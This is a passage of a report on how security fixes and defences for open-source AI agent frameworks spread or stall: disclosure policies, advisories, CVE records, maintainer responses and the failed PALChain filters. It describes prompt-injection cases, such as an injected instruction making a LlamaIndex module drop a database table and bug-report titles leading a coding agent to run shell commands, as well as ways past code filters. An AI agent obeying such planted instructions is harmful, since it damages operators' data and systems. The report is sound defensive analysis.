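# How Safety Measures Spread or Stall Across Open-Source AI Agent Frameworks

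## Agent frameworks and the route from a safety measure to its users

An agent framework is a software library or platform for building programs in which a large language model chooses and calls tools, for example to query a database, run code, edit a file or send a message. Many widely used frameworks are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change their code. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers had published more than a hundred open-source frameworks by October 2025. Each has its own maintainers, the people or organisations that review changes to a project and publish its releases. When someone finds a flaw in one framework, or designs a better defence for all of them, users benefit only after maintainers adopt the change, projects that build on the framework take it up, and operators of the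 finished programs install it and leave it on.

### One request, from prompt to result

A language model only returns text, which the framework turns into action. Shen, Dai and colleagues, in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, trace the steps in LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to outside data. One of its modules lets people question a database in plain English. Suppose a user asks for the total sales of each product. The module inserts the question into a prompt template, a block of prewritten instructions with gaps to fill, adds a description of the database's tables, and sends it all to the model. The model returns a query in SQL, the language used to query the database. The module extracts the query from the reply and runs it, which is the tool call, and the database returns rows of figures. In a longer task, the program adds these results to the next prompt so that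 the model can choose the next step, and this repeats until the task is done.

The flawed version of this module did not check what a query would do. A user who typed an instruction to ignore the earlier text and drop a table got a query that deletes the table, and the module ran that too. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Text placed in material an agent reads makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. The text can also come from someone other than the user. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in a copy of the workflow that sorts bug reports for the coding assistant Cline, where instructions in the reports' titles led an agent to run shell commands. Models offer no guarantee against such text, as Shen and colleagues point out, so much of the protection has to be in the software between the model's reply and the tool.

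### The projects and their maintainers

The oldest kind of framework is a library that programmers call from their own code. LangChain supplies components that a programmer links into chains. Its early design was poor at handling loops and tasks that need saved state, so the same company built LangGraph, which represents a workflow as a graph of steps. CrewAI assigns roles and tasks to several agents and organises them into a "crew". Visual builders such as Langflow and Flowise let people assemble an agent from on-screen blocks, with little or no code.

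A harness is the software around an agent's model. It supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Zhu and colleagues studied 40 harnesses for coding agents, 27 of them open source. They describe a loop of five stages: the harness assembles instructions, files and history; the model plans an action; the harness authorises it; the harness runs it or passes it on; and the outcome goes into the context for the next turn. Most safety measures that matter for agents act at the authorising stage or while the action runs.

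Agents can also connect to external tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol. In its *Specification* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the host is the application that contains the model, and servers offer tools, data and prompts. A client inside the host handles each connection to a server. The project behind the protocol counted 10,000 active servers in December 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and anyone can write and publish one.

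These projects build on one another. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, a study of 15 leading frameworks, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) note that CrewAI's developers first built it on LangChain's core and that Langflow's interface uses LangChain components directly. Programmers call LangChain a dependency of Langflow, and Langflow a dependent of LangChain. Wang and colleagues found that developers now mostly combine several frameworks in one agent, so the developers of a single application may be waiting on several sets of maintainers at once.

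Microsoft owns three of the frameworks in that study, and Google and OpenAI own one each. Start-ups own others, including LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI. Langflow belonged to a smaller company, DataStax, which IBM moved to buy in February 2025. Outsiders write much of the frameworks' code. Zhang and colleagues counted 5,362 people who had contributed code to LangChain and 145 for AgentScope, the smallest community in their sample. At least 58% of the early contributors to Microsoft's Agent Framework showed signs of working for Microsoft, while only about 1% of LangChain's early contributors had a visible tie to LangChain itself. A company can direct its employees to work on security but can only ask volunteers to do so, though it still decides which of their changes to accept.

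No single body has authority over all these owners. The nearest thing to one is the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded in December 2025 and to which Anthropic gave MCP. Its board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction, according to the MCP project. The Linux Foundation likewise said, in a statement quoted by the technology news site The Stack, that no single member can steer alone and that technical decisions belong to maintainers and steering committees. Most of the frameworks named above are also outside the foundation.

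The November 2025 version of MCP, a shared protocol, requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves enforcement to whoever builds the host. Open-source licences also let anyone copy a framework and maintain it separately, and the original maintainers have no control over the copy. Each project therefore has to be persuaded separately to adopt a safety measure.

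### Fixes, defences and the stages they must pass

The safety measures that take this route are either fixes or defences designed in research. A fix repairs a known flaw in specific versions of a piece of software, and can be tested by repeating an attack that worked before, which should now fail. A defence designed in research protects against a class of attacks, including ones nobody has tried yet. For example, network isolation blocks an agent's outgoing connections except to approved addresses, so that a hijacked agent cannot send data elsewhere. Permission checks make the harness ask a person or consult a rule before it runs a command. Path restriction limits the agent to reading and writing in chosen folders.

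Fixes and defences go through the same stages, but the person who reported a flaw is usually waiting for its fix, and there is often a date when the details become public. A defence has no deadline, and no public database lists the frameworks that lack it. Defences also tend to inconvenience users by blocking actions or adding prompts, so many maintainers ship them as opt-in safeguards, which stay off until the user enables them.

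| Stage | Fix for a known flaw | Defence designed in research |
|---|---|---|
| Reported or published | A finder tells the maintainers about the flaw | Researchers publish the design, with or without code |
| Accepted | The maintainers agree that the flaw is theirs to repair | The maintainers agree that the defence belongs in their project |
| Built | Someone writes and tests the change | Someone adapts the design to the framework's own code |
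| Released | The maintainers publish a fixed version | The maintainers publish a version with the defence, on or off by default |
| Taken up by dependents | Projects that use the framework move to the fixed version | Those projects also keep the defence enabled or offer it to their users |
| Installed | Operators update the systems they run | Operators update the systems they run |
| Left on | Operators do not return to the old version | Operators enable the defence if it is off and do not disable it later |

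A safety measure can pass a stage but become less effective in the process. Maintainers may block the one attack described in a report but miss its variants, or adopt a research design without the part that made it work. Fidelity is the degree to which an adopted measure keeps the property that made the original effective, and it matters most at the building stage.

Even a good patch won't reach users if the project's maintainers regard the dangerous behaviour as the purpose of the tool. When the LlamaIndex flaw was reported, a maintainer replied that text-to-SQL features will always have exploits and that the developers who use them must do so safely. Shen and colleagues record similar replies from other projects.

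A new release does not reach users by itself. Maintainers publish it to a package registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, from which other projects download it. Willis (2025), of Google's security team Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the period when a fix exists but products that depend on the fixed software have not yet included it. Willis's examples were chips and their drivers, but Langflow depends on LangChain in the same way. Willis argues that, for end users, a flaw is fixed only once the update is on their device.

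### Advisories, CVE numbers and the 90 days

Dependents and operators can act on a fix only if they hear of it. Their main source is the security advisory, a public record of a flaw, the versions affected and the version that fixes it. An advisory on GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, lists the package, the range of affected versions, a severity rating, the type of weakness and, where one exists, a CVE number (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*). A CVE number identifies a flaw in the international public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that different databases and tools can refer to the same flaw. The LlamaIndex flaw is CVE-2024-23751. Having a CVE number means that a flaw has been catalogued, but not that the maintainers accepted it or that a fix exists. Some flaws never get a number because developers receive them as ordinary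 bug reports and fix them without announcing it.

The severity score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates from 0 to 10 how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much damage follows. Among the 221 agent flaws that Shen and colleagues collected, those that let an attacker run code averaged 9.24, while those that redirect a user to an untrusted website averaged 4.30. The score does not measure how many people run the affected software, so a high score on a little-used tool may matter less than a moderate one on LangChain.

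People who find a security flaw seldom publish it at once. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the maintainers privately, give them time to prepare a fix, and publish the details after an agreed or announced period, usually 90 days. Project Zero's 2021 policy added 30 days for users to install the patch if the maintainers fixed the flaw within the 90 days.

That norm is now changing quickly, because AI models find flaws faster and different finders increasingly find the same flaw. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists, with narrow exceptions. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published on 16 November 2026,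 sets a period of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027.

The two policies differ on what should happen after a patch. Anthropic will still withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch is available. Silvanovich considers this delay nearly useless because attackers can use language models to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. The argument is especially strong for open-source frameworks, because the repaired code is public as soon as the maintainers release it.

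### Measuring delay and reach

Two quantities describe how well a measure travels. The total delay is the sum of the delays at each stage:

T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

The fix lag is the time from the report of a flaw to a fixed release, and the adoption lag is the time from that release to its use by a dependent project or a running system. In an invented example, the maintainers need 25 days to accept, build and release a fix, a dependent project needs another 60 to move to the new version, and an operator needs 45 more to install it. The fix lag is only 25 of the 130 days, and the operator still runs flawed software for 105 days after the fix is released. Shortening the disclosure period from 90 days to 30 would reduce these times only if it made someone along the route work faster, as Project Zero hopes. Some vendors warned Silvanovich that a deadline they could not meet might have the opposite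 effect, and that they would stop trying.

The average delays at each stage add up to the average total delay, but the medians generally do not add up to the median total. The sum also covers only measures that reach users. Measures that stop on the way have no finite delay, and a study that leaves them out will make the route look faster than it is.

Reach is the share of the possible protection that arrives. It is the product of the shares that pass each stage, each taken among the cases that passed the stage before:

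R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose, again with invented figures, that maintainers fix 80% of flaws, 75% of those fixes work, 60% of dependents update to a working fix, and 70% of those dependents' operators install the update. Then R = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.252, so about 25% of the possible protection reaches users, although no single stage lost more than 40%. The first two figures are fairly close to observed rates. In Shen and colleagues' data, developers tried to repair 72% of flaws, and 73% of those attempts were effective.

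Reach cannot exceed the smallest share in the chain, which is 60% here. Raising that share to 70% increases reach to 29.4%, while raising the share of flaws fixed by ten percentage points increases it to 28.4%. The difference is modest, so an improvement at a stronger stage may still be the better choice if it takes less effort.

The share for each stage should be measured only among the cases that passed the stage before, because careful operators may tend to choose careful suppliers. If 70% of all operators install updates, but 90% of those whose suppliers have updated do so, the right figure for the last stage is 90% and reach is 32.4%. Multiplying shares from separate studies of separate populations can therefore overstate or understate reach. The simple product also treats every flaw and every dependent as equally important. If the projects that respond well also have the most users,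 the product understates the protection that reaches users. Any figure for reach also needs a date, since more operators will have updated after a year than after a month.

Adding up the delays at each stage overstates the total when a stage can start before the previous one ends. In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a process for handling critical flaws in widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes its five stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. Selected distributors, hosting providers and security firms then get early notice so that they can prepare. Governments join next, followed by more operators, and after the release the responders help with installation. The maintainers decide who hears first. OpenAI modelled the process on a two-month effort to address flaws in the programming language PHP. According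 to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's own maintainers led the fixes and the release.

Early notice lets dependents start their work before the fix is public, which shortens the time when attackers can read the patch but users do not yet have it. It also raises the risk of a leak, and it works only for dependents whom the maintainers can identify and trust. An open-source agent framework may have thousands of dependents unknown to its maintainers, and they learn of the flaw only from the public advisory.

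## How flaws are reported and recorded

Before an advisory exists, someone has to find a flaw, work out who maintains the software, report it to them privately, and persuade them that the behaviour is a flaw. The process can fail at any of these steps, usually without leaving a public record.

### Reaching a maintainer

Someone who finds a flaw usually looks first for a SECURITY.md file in the project's repository, the online folder that holds its code. In it, maintainers give an address for reports and list the versions they still support. GitHub also offers private reporting, which a project's owners have to switch on. It adds a form to the project's page, and the finder's report becomes a draft advisory that only the finder and the maintainers can see. They can discuss the flaw there, test a fix in a private copy of the code, and publish the draft once the fix is out.

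Without either of these, the finder has poor options. An email to an address in the project's old files may go to someone who left years ago. A public issue, the ordinary way to report a bug, will probably reach the maintainers, but any attacker who is watching can read it too. A careful finder posts only a request for a private contact, but the 90 days may run out before anyone answers.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 live MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and ran automated attack tests against 414 of them. Padilla, an independent researcher working alone, checked the strongest findings by hand and wrote 68 advisories in about ten weeks. Most MCP server developers were individuals, and many had no SECURITY.md file, security contact or process for handling reports. Padilla opened public issues where private reporting was unavailable.

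Some developers acknowledged the report and patched the flaw within 24 hours. Others did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned their repositories while the code was still running on public servers. Because most of the 90-day embargoes had not ended, Padilla gives no response rates but promises them for a later version. At the time of writing, 19 of the 68 advisories were public. An advisory became public when a maintainer responded or its embargo expired, and few embargoes can have expired within ten weeks. Maintainers had therefore probably responded to a little over a quarter of the reports, and perhaps to more, since some may have replied but still been working on a fix.

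Servers are also harder to keep track of than packages. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Someone who finds a flaw may have nobody left to notify. A server's disappearance does not mean the flaw was fixed, and the same code can return at another address. The study covers only servers reachable over the internet, not the many that run on users' own computers.

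The number of possible reports is much larger than 68. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (*MCP-in-SoS*, 2026) ran code-scanning tools on 222 open-source MCP servers and found at least one weakness in 191 of them, or 86%. These are warnings about patterns in the code, and an attacker may be unable to exploit many of them. Padilla's 68 reports had each passed a manual check. Such checks are slow, and if the finder skips one, it is left to the maintainer.

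### Agreeing on what counts as a vulnerability

Maintainers have to decide whether each report describes a vulnerability, and prompt injection makes this harder. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker (2025) argues that prompt injection is very often how an attack is delivered and almost never the root cause. In the LlamaIndex case, the instruction to drop a table would be the delivery, and the flaw would be that the module ran the resulting query unchecked. A report that identifies the missing check shows maintainers what to fix. Thacker, who hunts bugs for the bounties companies pay, says that confusing the two costs bug hunters money and leads developers to prioritize fixes wrongly.

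Check Point, a security company, received several different responses to one research project. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, its researchers Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal presented eleven flaws in six frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Most of the flaws were types that security teams have known for decades, according to *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026), a summary that draws on The Register's report of the talk.

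The three LangGraph flaws went through the usual process, and all received CVE numbers and fixes, Check Point reports. LangGraph can save an agent's state, for example in a SQLite database, so that the agent can resume later. The first flaw let an attacker add a made-up row to the results of a database query. LangGraph treated the row as saved state and rebuilt it into objects, and a second flaw in that step let the attacker run code on the server. The third was an injection flaw like the first, in the version that stores state in Redis, another database. The attack worked only on self-hosted systems that passed user-controlled filters to the database, so LangChain's hosted service was not affected.

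The advisory for the second flaw treats it as usable only after an attacker has gained a foothold some other way, as morphic points out. That is reasonable for the flaw alone, but the first flaw supplied the foothold. Each advisory covers a single flaw, so an operator who reads them one at a time may underestimate the combined risk.

Google's response is harder to establish. Check Point found that a development assistant built into ADK could write files, and that an attacker could use it to run Python code and read the credentials available to the program. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, adds that the assistant had no authentication by default and that ADK's own cloud deployment command published the assistant along with the program. The Register reported that Google first disputed the finding, then made changes and paid a bounty of $3,133.70.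 morphic looked for a Google advisory confirming this sequence but found none. Callahan gives the same account and calls the fix partial, but cites The Register, so the account is not independent confirmation. Neither source explains why Google first disputed the finding.

Microsoft accepted that its framework had a flaw but issued no CVE number. One user could plant a payload in an agent's saved state that would run on the server when another user rewound the session. Microsoft paid $10,000 and hardened the framework. It told The Register that it hadn't assigned a number because the framework was not yet generally available when the report came in. It did publish advisories for comparable flaws in Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft framework. The distinction has some basis because a preview version probably has fewer users, but anyone who had built on the preview needed the warning as much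 as a user of a finished product.

Tal gave larger totals of 21 findings reported and 12 CVE numbers assigned in a Claroty podcast interview, *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. Tal's targets included software from the hosting company Cloudflare, which is not among the six frameworks, and this probably explains part of the difference.

All the vendors paid bounties, according to Tal. A bounty rewards the person who found the flaw but does not inform users. morphic describes another case from 2026, in which the researcher Aonan Guan showed that text placed on GitHub could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub expose secrets. All three companies paid bounties, but when The Next Web reported the findings in April, none of the flaws had a CVE number or a public advisory.

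### From advisory to warning

When the maintainers of a project on GitHub publish an advisory, GitHub's staff review it and add it to the GitHub Advisory Database. The database stores the package name and the version numbers in separate fields so that programs can read them. Maintainers can also request a CVE number from an organisation authorised to assign one, such as GitHub. Large vendors such as Google assign numbers for their own products.

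A scanning tool looks up the name of each package a program uses in one or more databases of recorded flaws and checks whether the installed version falls in an affected range. If it does, the tool warns the developer and names the version to install. Many projects run such a tool whenever their code changes. The tool does not examine the packages' code, so it can warn only about flaws that somebody has recorded.

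CVE-2026-4810 is a critical flaw in ADK that let anyone who could reach an ADK server run code on it without logging in. Google Cloud reserved the number on 25 March 2026 and published the details on 13 April, according to the copy of the record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026). Timestamps in Vulners' *CVE-2026-4810* (2026) show that the record entered the main CVE list at 08:35 that day and within an hour had reached the US National Vulnerability Database (09:16) and GitHub's database (09:31). The Python community's advisory database added its entry only on 29 June, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-344* (2026), so a tool that relied on that database alone would have given no warning for eleven weeks. By 3 June, before that entry appeared, a ready-made test for finding servers with the flaw was available, which attackers can use as easily as defenders.

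The description in the record is also ambiguous about which versions are affected. It gives the affected versions as 1.7.0 "through 1.28.1" and the patched version as 1.28.1, so a literal reader would think the patched version was still flawed. This is one reason databases keep a separate field for the first fixed version.

GitHub's review can also take time. Shifat and colleagues cite a finding by Segal and colleagues that delays built into the review process hold back information users could act on. During that wait, the advisory may be public on the project's own page, but most tools cannot yet match it to any software.

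Tal told Claroty that Cloudflare confirmed two critical flaws in workerd, the program that runs customers' code on its servers, and paid well for them, but declined to issue a CVE number or an advisory, citing project policy. Cloudflare updates its own servers, so customers there need no advisory, but it also distributes workerd through npm for people to run themselves. Someone who had set their project to stay on the January version would get no alert from any tool, and Tal said the release notes for the repaired version in June did not mention the flaws either. This account comes only from Check Point, and Cloudflare may describe its policy differently.

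A missing CVE number alone is less serious. Tools can read GitHub's advisories and vendors' notices directly, as morphic notes, but without a shared number it is harder to tell whether two records describe the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-4810 in Google's ADK and the ADK flaw that Check Point presented in August both involve missing authentication and let an attacker run code. Check Point's finding had no CVE number as of 6 August, and the published descriptions don't establish whether the two are the same flaw, so an operator who patched in April can't easily tell whether there is more to fix.

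### What the counts of advisories measure

Two studies have counted the resulting advisories. Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's database for entries from January 2025 to January 2026 that contained words such as "llm", "langchain" or "mcp", and found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. Advisories have no field for whether a language model is involved, so they had to sort the packages by hand after reading each one's documentation. Software built around language models accounted for 226 of the advisories, supporting software such as databases for 34, and packages with no real connection to language models for the remaining 35.

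Most of the flaws were ordinary, and the team found no new type of coding error specific to language models. The most common type was code injection, in which a program runs text from outside as code, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialisation (the kind of flaw behind the LangGraph attack) followed with 22 each. To see how attackers reached these errors, two of its members classified a random sample of 100 advisories using a published list of risks for language-model applications. Of these, 44 involved weak components or dependencies, 20 involved agents with too much power to act, and 18 involved prompt injection, with some advisories in several groups. Ten involved both prompt injection and an agent with too much power. The standard label on such an advisory would be "command injection", which is correct, but a defender could not tell from it that the attack might begin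 with a document the agent reads.

About four in five of the advisories had a fix when the team collected the data, but only 12 of the 22 for Go packages did. Shifat and colleagues cite an earlier study of Python packages by Alfadel and colleagues, in which more than half of the flaws were still unfixed when they became public. That study measured fixes at publication, whereas some of the newer flaws had up to a year after publication to receive one. Both figures leave out flaws that nobody reported and reports that maintainers ignored. Maintainers often wait for a fix before they publish an advisory, so the database will tend to make them look more responsive than they are. The keyword search also misses flaws in agent software whose advisories use none of the chosen words.

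A later study, Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, examined all 1,352 advisories that GitHub reviewed from January to June 2026 for packages on PyPI, the Python registry. AI software's share of them rose from 16% in January to 34% in June. Of the AI advisories, 71% were rated high or critical in severity, compared with 45% of the rest. Access control failures were prominent, such as letting one user open another's records or leaving a sensitive function open to anyone.

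Costa also found that 20% of the AI advisories had no CVE number (69 of 347), compared with 10% of the others (98 of 1,005). Costa writes for Safety, a company that sells a vulnerability database, and the article promotes the product as a way to close this gap. The data are public, so others can check the count. But the article compares the product with tools that rely on CVE numbers alone, and a tool that reads GitHub's database would find all 1,352 advisories.

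PraisonAI, an agent framework, accounted for over a third of the AI advisories. It had 120 across its three packages, including 38 published on a single day in June. LangChain and its related packages had six over the six months. Judging frameworks by their number of advisories would make PraisonAI look twenty times as dangerous as LangChain.

A systematic audit may explain why PraisonAI has so many advisories. Costa infers that someone audited the whole project because many of the advisories trace the flaw line by line from the attacker's input to the point of damage, often in the same style, and they arrived in bursts. Costa could not tell from the records whether AI did the work. The flaws were real, and 83% were rated high or critical. All 120 advisories name a fixed version, as do all 78 for Open WebUI, the next project on the list. PraisonAI's maintainers were evidently receiving reports,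 accepting them and releasing fixes. A project with no advisories might have better code, but it might also have had no auditor or no working address for reports.

Costa excluded PraisonAI only when rechecking the growth in AI advisories. The number still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, across 20 projects, so the growth is broader than one audit. The figures for severity, types of flaw and missing CVE numbers all include PraisonAI. If that project requests CVE numbers more or less often than others do, including it could change the 20% figure considerably.

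When an advisory lists a fixed version, it means that the maintainers released something they regard as a repair. Testing is needed to establish whether the repair stops the attack. Advisories also seldom record when the finder first wrote to the maintainers, so readers usually cannot work out the fix lag from the database.

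## How maintainers respond and how well their fixes work

Shen and colleagues checked repairs in this way for 221 flaws in 50 popular open-source agent projects. They searched GitHub for "llm agent", took the 100 results with the most stars, and added projects from two public lists of agent software. They then dropped anything with fewer than 1,000 stars and manually removed anything that was not an agent program. Of the 123 projects left, they kept the 50 with the most stars. They call these "agent apps", but the group includes frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex as well as finished agents.

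They collected the flaws from the CVE database, the projects' GitHub advisories, and GitHub issues containing words such as "security" or "vulnerability". The issues add flaws that developers fixed without an advisory, but the collection still misses unpublished private reports that maintainers ignored. The sample also favours projects with active maintainers, so the results are probably better than they would be for the abandoned servers that Padilla found.

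The team then labelled each flaw by hand. Developers acted on 133 (60%) within 60 days and on another 26 after that. They did nothing about the remaining 62, replying to the report in 10 cases and ignoring or disputing it in the other 52.

The study calls action within 60 days "high priority" and later action "low priority". Shen and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted threshold exists and chose 60 days based on their own experience. The dates alone can't establish priority, since a repair may be late because it was difficult or because the maintainer was overloaded. The "no response" category is also broad, covering both maintainers who argued that a report was wrong and those who never answered.

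Developers acted on 159 of the 221 reported flaws, taking a median of 11 days and a mean of 30.3. A quarter of the 159 took two days or less, a quarter took 50 days or more, and the slowest took 209. If the 62 flaws that nobody acted on count as slower than the rest, the median for all 221 is the time taken for the 111th fastest, which is about 70% of the way through the 159. That puts it between 11 and 50 days, probably closer to 50.

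### What the maintainers changed

Shen and colleagues sorted the developers' actions into six types. The counts add up to 179 because developers sometimes took more than one action against the same flaw.

| Action | What the developers did | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Added rules that permit or block certain inputs | 93 |
| Secure replacement | Rewrote the risky code in a safer way | 34 |
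| Security notice | Warned users in the code, in the documentation or while the program runs | 25 |
| Removal | Deleted the risky feature | 13 |
| Move to an experimental package | Put the code in a separate package and disclaimed responsibility for its security | 12 |
| Isolation | Ran the risky function in a closed environment, such as a container | 2 |

Sanitisation is popular because it is cheap. A developer can usually add a few checks and leave the rest of the code alone.

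After these actions, attackers could no longer exploit 104 of the 159 flaws. They could still exploit 43, and they could exploit the other 12 only if users had configured the software badly. The study's total of 116 effective repairs, or 73.0%, includes those 12. Without them, the rate is 65%. Developers closed 47% of all 221 flaws in a way that does not depend on the user.

In 17 of the 43 failures, maintainers only added a warning or moved the code to an experimental package. Neither step changes what the code does, so an attack that worked before will still work. A warning protects a system only if its operator reads, understands and acts on it. Arguably, these 17 were never attempts at repair, and leaving them out raises the success rate to 116 of 142, or 82%.

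Another 24 failures were filters with gaps that attackers could use. Developers used filters for 93 flaws, so about a quarter failed this way and most held. Filters work best when a developer can list in advance everything the software should be allowed to do. In October 2023 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported such a case in LangChain. One of its modules read a website's sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages, and loaded every address on the list. A malicious sitemap could include addresses inside a company's private network, and the module would fetch those pages too. LangChain fixed this by restricting the module to approved domains and letting users choose them. A program that copies a website seldom needs to go anywhere else, so the rule rarely gets in users' way.

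Such a rule is much harder to write when a language model produces the code or database query that a tool will run. In 52 of the 221 flaws, including the LlamaIndex flaw, the model's output went into a tool without a proper check. These flaws accounted for 24 of the 43 failed repairs, and those 24 probably overlap with the 24 failed filters. So 46% of the flaws of this type ended in a failed repair, compared with 11% of the others (19 of 169).

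### The repairs to PALChain

PALChain is a LangChain module that answers maths questions by running code. The user asks a question in ordinary words, a language model writes a short Python program to work out the answer, and the module runs the program and returns the result.

At first, PALChain ran whatever code the model wrote. Anyone who could put an instruction into the question could make the server run other commands, including one to delete its files. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-36258, and OSV's *PYSEC-2023-98* (2023) dates the record to 3 July 2023.

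Later that month LangChain moved the module out of its main package. In a GitHub discussion, it said that it would move every component with a CVE number, along with others that ran arbitrary Python or SQL, to a new package called langchain-experimental. It released the new package on 22 July and left the old copies in the main package for about another week so that people could switch. LangChain (2023) explained the decision in the post *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*. A model's output can be unsafe to pass to other systems because the model has made a mistake or someone has manipulated it. The company wanted a main package that was fit for production and a separate one where it could accept risky ideas quickly.

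The move gave some warning to developers who used a moved component. When they updated the main package they got an error, and to continue they had to install something with "experimental" in its name. But according to the discussion there would be "Zero changes to functionality", so they were installing the same code. Yet OSV's record lists only the main package as affected, and gives version 0.0.247, which removed PALChain from that package, as the fixed version. A scanning tool that relied on this record would have stopped warning developers who followed LangChain's instructions and kept using PALChain.

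LangChain's developers also tried to make the module itself safer with a filter. Before running a program, PALChain analysed its syntax and rejected it if it imported other modules or called one of four functions that the developers considered dangerous. On 1 September 2023 Palo Alto Networks told LangChain that the filter did not cover another way to load a module in Python. LangChain put a warning on the package's page the next day and later extended the list of forbidden functions. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023), the public record of the flaw, appeared on 9 October.

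The longer list failed as well. Python programs can inspect their own objects and use them to reach a forbidden function indirectly. Safety's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) recorded this gap on 26 February 2024, and the developers blocked those routes too. By then at least one maintainer had given up on the approach. Shen and colleagues quote this maintainer changing the title of a proposed fix because "I don't think we can claim that it fixes arbitrary code execution". The maintainer argued that a filter that lists what to forbid, instead of what to permit, can never guarantee safety.

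A fourth record, GitLab's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024), appeared on 16 June 2024. It describes the previous fix as incomplete, this time because the package gave access to a Python interpreter without an opt-in step. Version 0.0.61 fixed this by changing the default so that developers had to opt in to the interpreter, rather than by trying to recognise dangerous code.

Shen and colleagues describe the move to the experimental package as the last step, taken after the filters had failed. The records' dates put the move before at least the later repairs, and a summary by Safety places all the repair attempts in the experimental package. The order affects how one measures the delay. By OSV's record, the fix took about four weeks, from 3 July to the removal around the end of the month. Developers who kept using PALChain waited nearly a year, until June 2024, and then received a switch rather than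 a working filter.

Each repair would have stopped the attack that prompted it, but none of the filters fully prevented strangers from using a question to run commands on the server. A fix's fidelity has to be judged by whether it prevents this, which means looking for variants of the reported attack.

LangChain has since retired the experimental package, and its repository is now archived. LangChain warns on the package's PyPI page, which is still up, that parts of the code may be dangerous outside an isolated environment and that code without a security notice is not necessarily safe. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source packages, still counted 2.5 million monthly downloads and 51 packages that depend on it. Automated systems account for many downloads, so the number of users is far smaller, but those users can no longer expect a fix if someone finds another gap.

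### Feature or flaw

Maintainers who decline to fix flaws of this kind have reasons worth taking seriously. MetaGPT, for example, is an agent that writes software and tests it by running it. A user may ask it for a tool that clears old files from a disk, and testing that tool means deleting files. Banning deletion would break the product, but allowing it would let an attacker delete files too. When someone reported that attackers could run code through MetaGPT, one of its developers called the report reasonable "in a certain sense" but said that there was always a trade-off between security and functionality.

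A Langflow developer rejected a similar report outright. The developer thought no update to the component was worth making, because there are too many ways to escape even from a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted code. In the developer's view, administrators should know this and not let any client run code. A LlamaIndex maintainer replied to the text-to-SQL report that, under the project's written policy in SECURITY.md, SQL flaws generally do not qualify for a bounty or a CVE number.

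PALChain's history supports the claim that no list of forbidden operations is complete. A list of permitted operations avoids the problem, but Shen and colleagues object that it would remove the open-ended usefulness people want from an agent. That objection is convincing for MetaGPT, which may have to write almost any kind of program, but less so for PALChain, because arithmetic needs only a small part of Python. A short list of permitted operations would probably have served most PALChain users. Shen and colleagues suggest something similar when they advise developers to split broad tools into narrow ones. For example, a data-analysis agent could have separate tools for fetching, processing and plotting data, and a developer could write a manageable set of permissions for each.

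The Langflow developer's point about sandboxes is weaker than it seems, because an attacker needs a second flaw to escape one, and many attackers won't have it. Shen and colleagues note that giving every session its own container becomes impractical with millions of users, and that a container cannot help when the agent's job is to change a real database. But developers used isolation for only 2 of the 159 flaws they acted on, which suggests that most had not run into these limits.

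A stronger argument is that responsibility lies with the integrator, the developer who builds a product with the framework. A text-to-SQL tool that one analyst uses on a copy of a database is much less dangerous than the same tool on a public website, and the maintainers cannot know which of these an integrator is building. Palo Alto Networks, which found the gap in PALChain's filter, also wrote that mitigation depends heavily on how people use the library.

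Shen and colleagues doubt that users will configure such software safely, arguing that users typically lack the expertise and that many care more about convenience. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because they examined projects and not the systems that people run. Their data therefore can't show how many installations were exposed to the 12 flaws that depend on configuration.

Maintainers can let integrators decide whether to use a risky feature and still make it harder to enable by mistake. After the last PALChain repair, integrators could still run model-written code, but they had to turn that ability on, so they at least learned that it existed. Where running code is the product, a safe default like this is better than a blocklist or a refusal, and it takes maintainers little work. It does not protect an integrator who turns the feature on and then exposes it to strangers.

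### Comparing rates of failure

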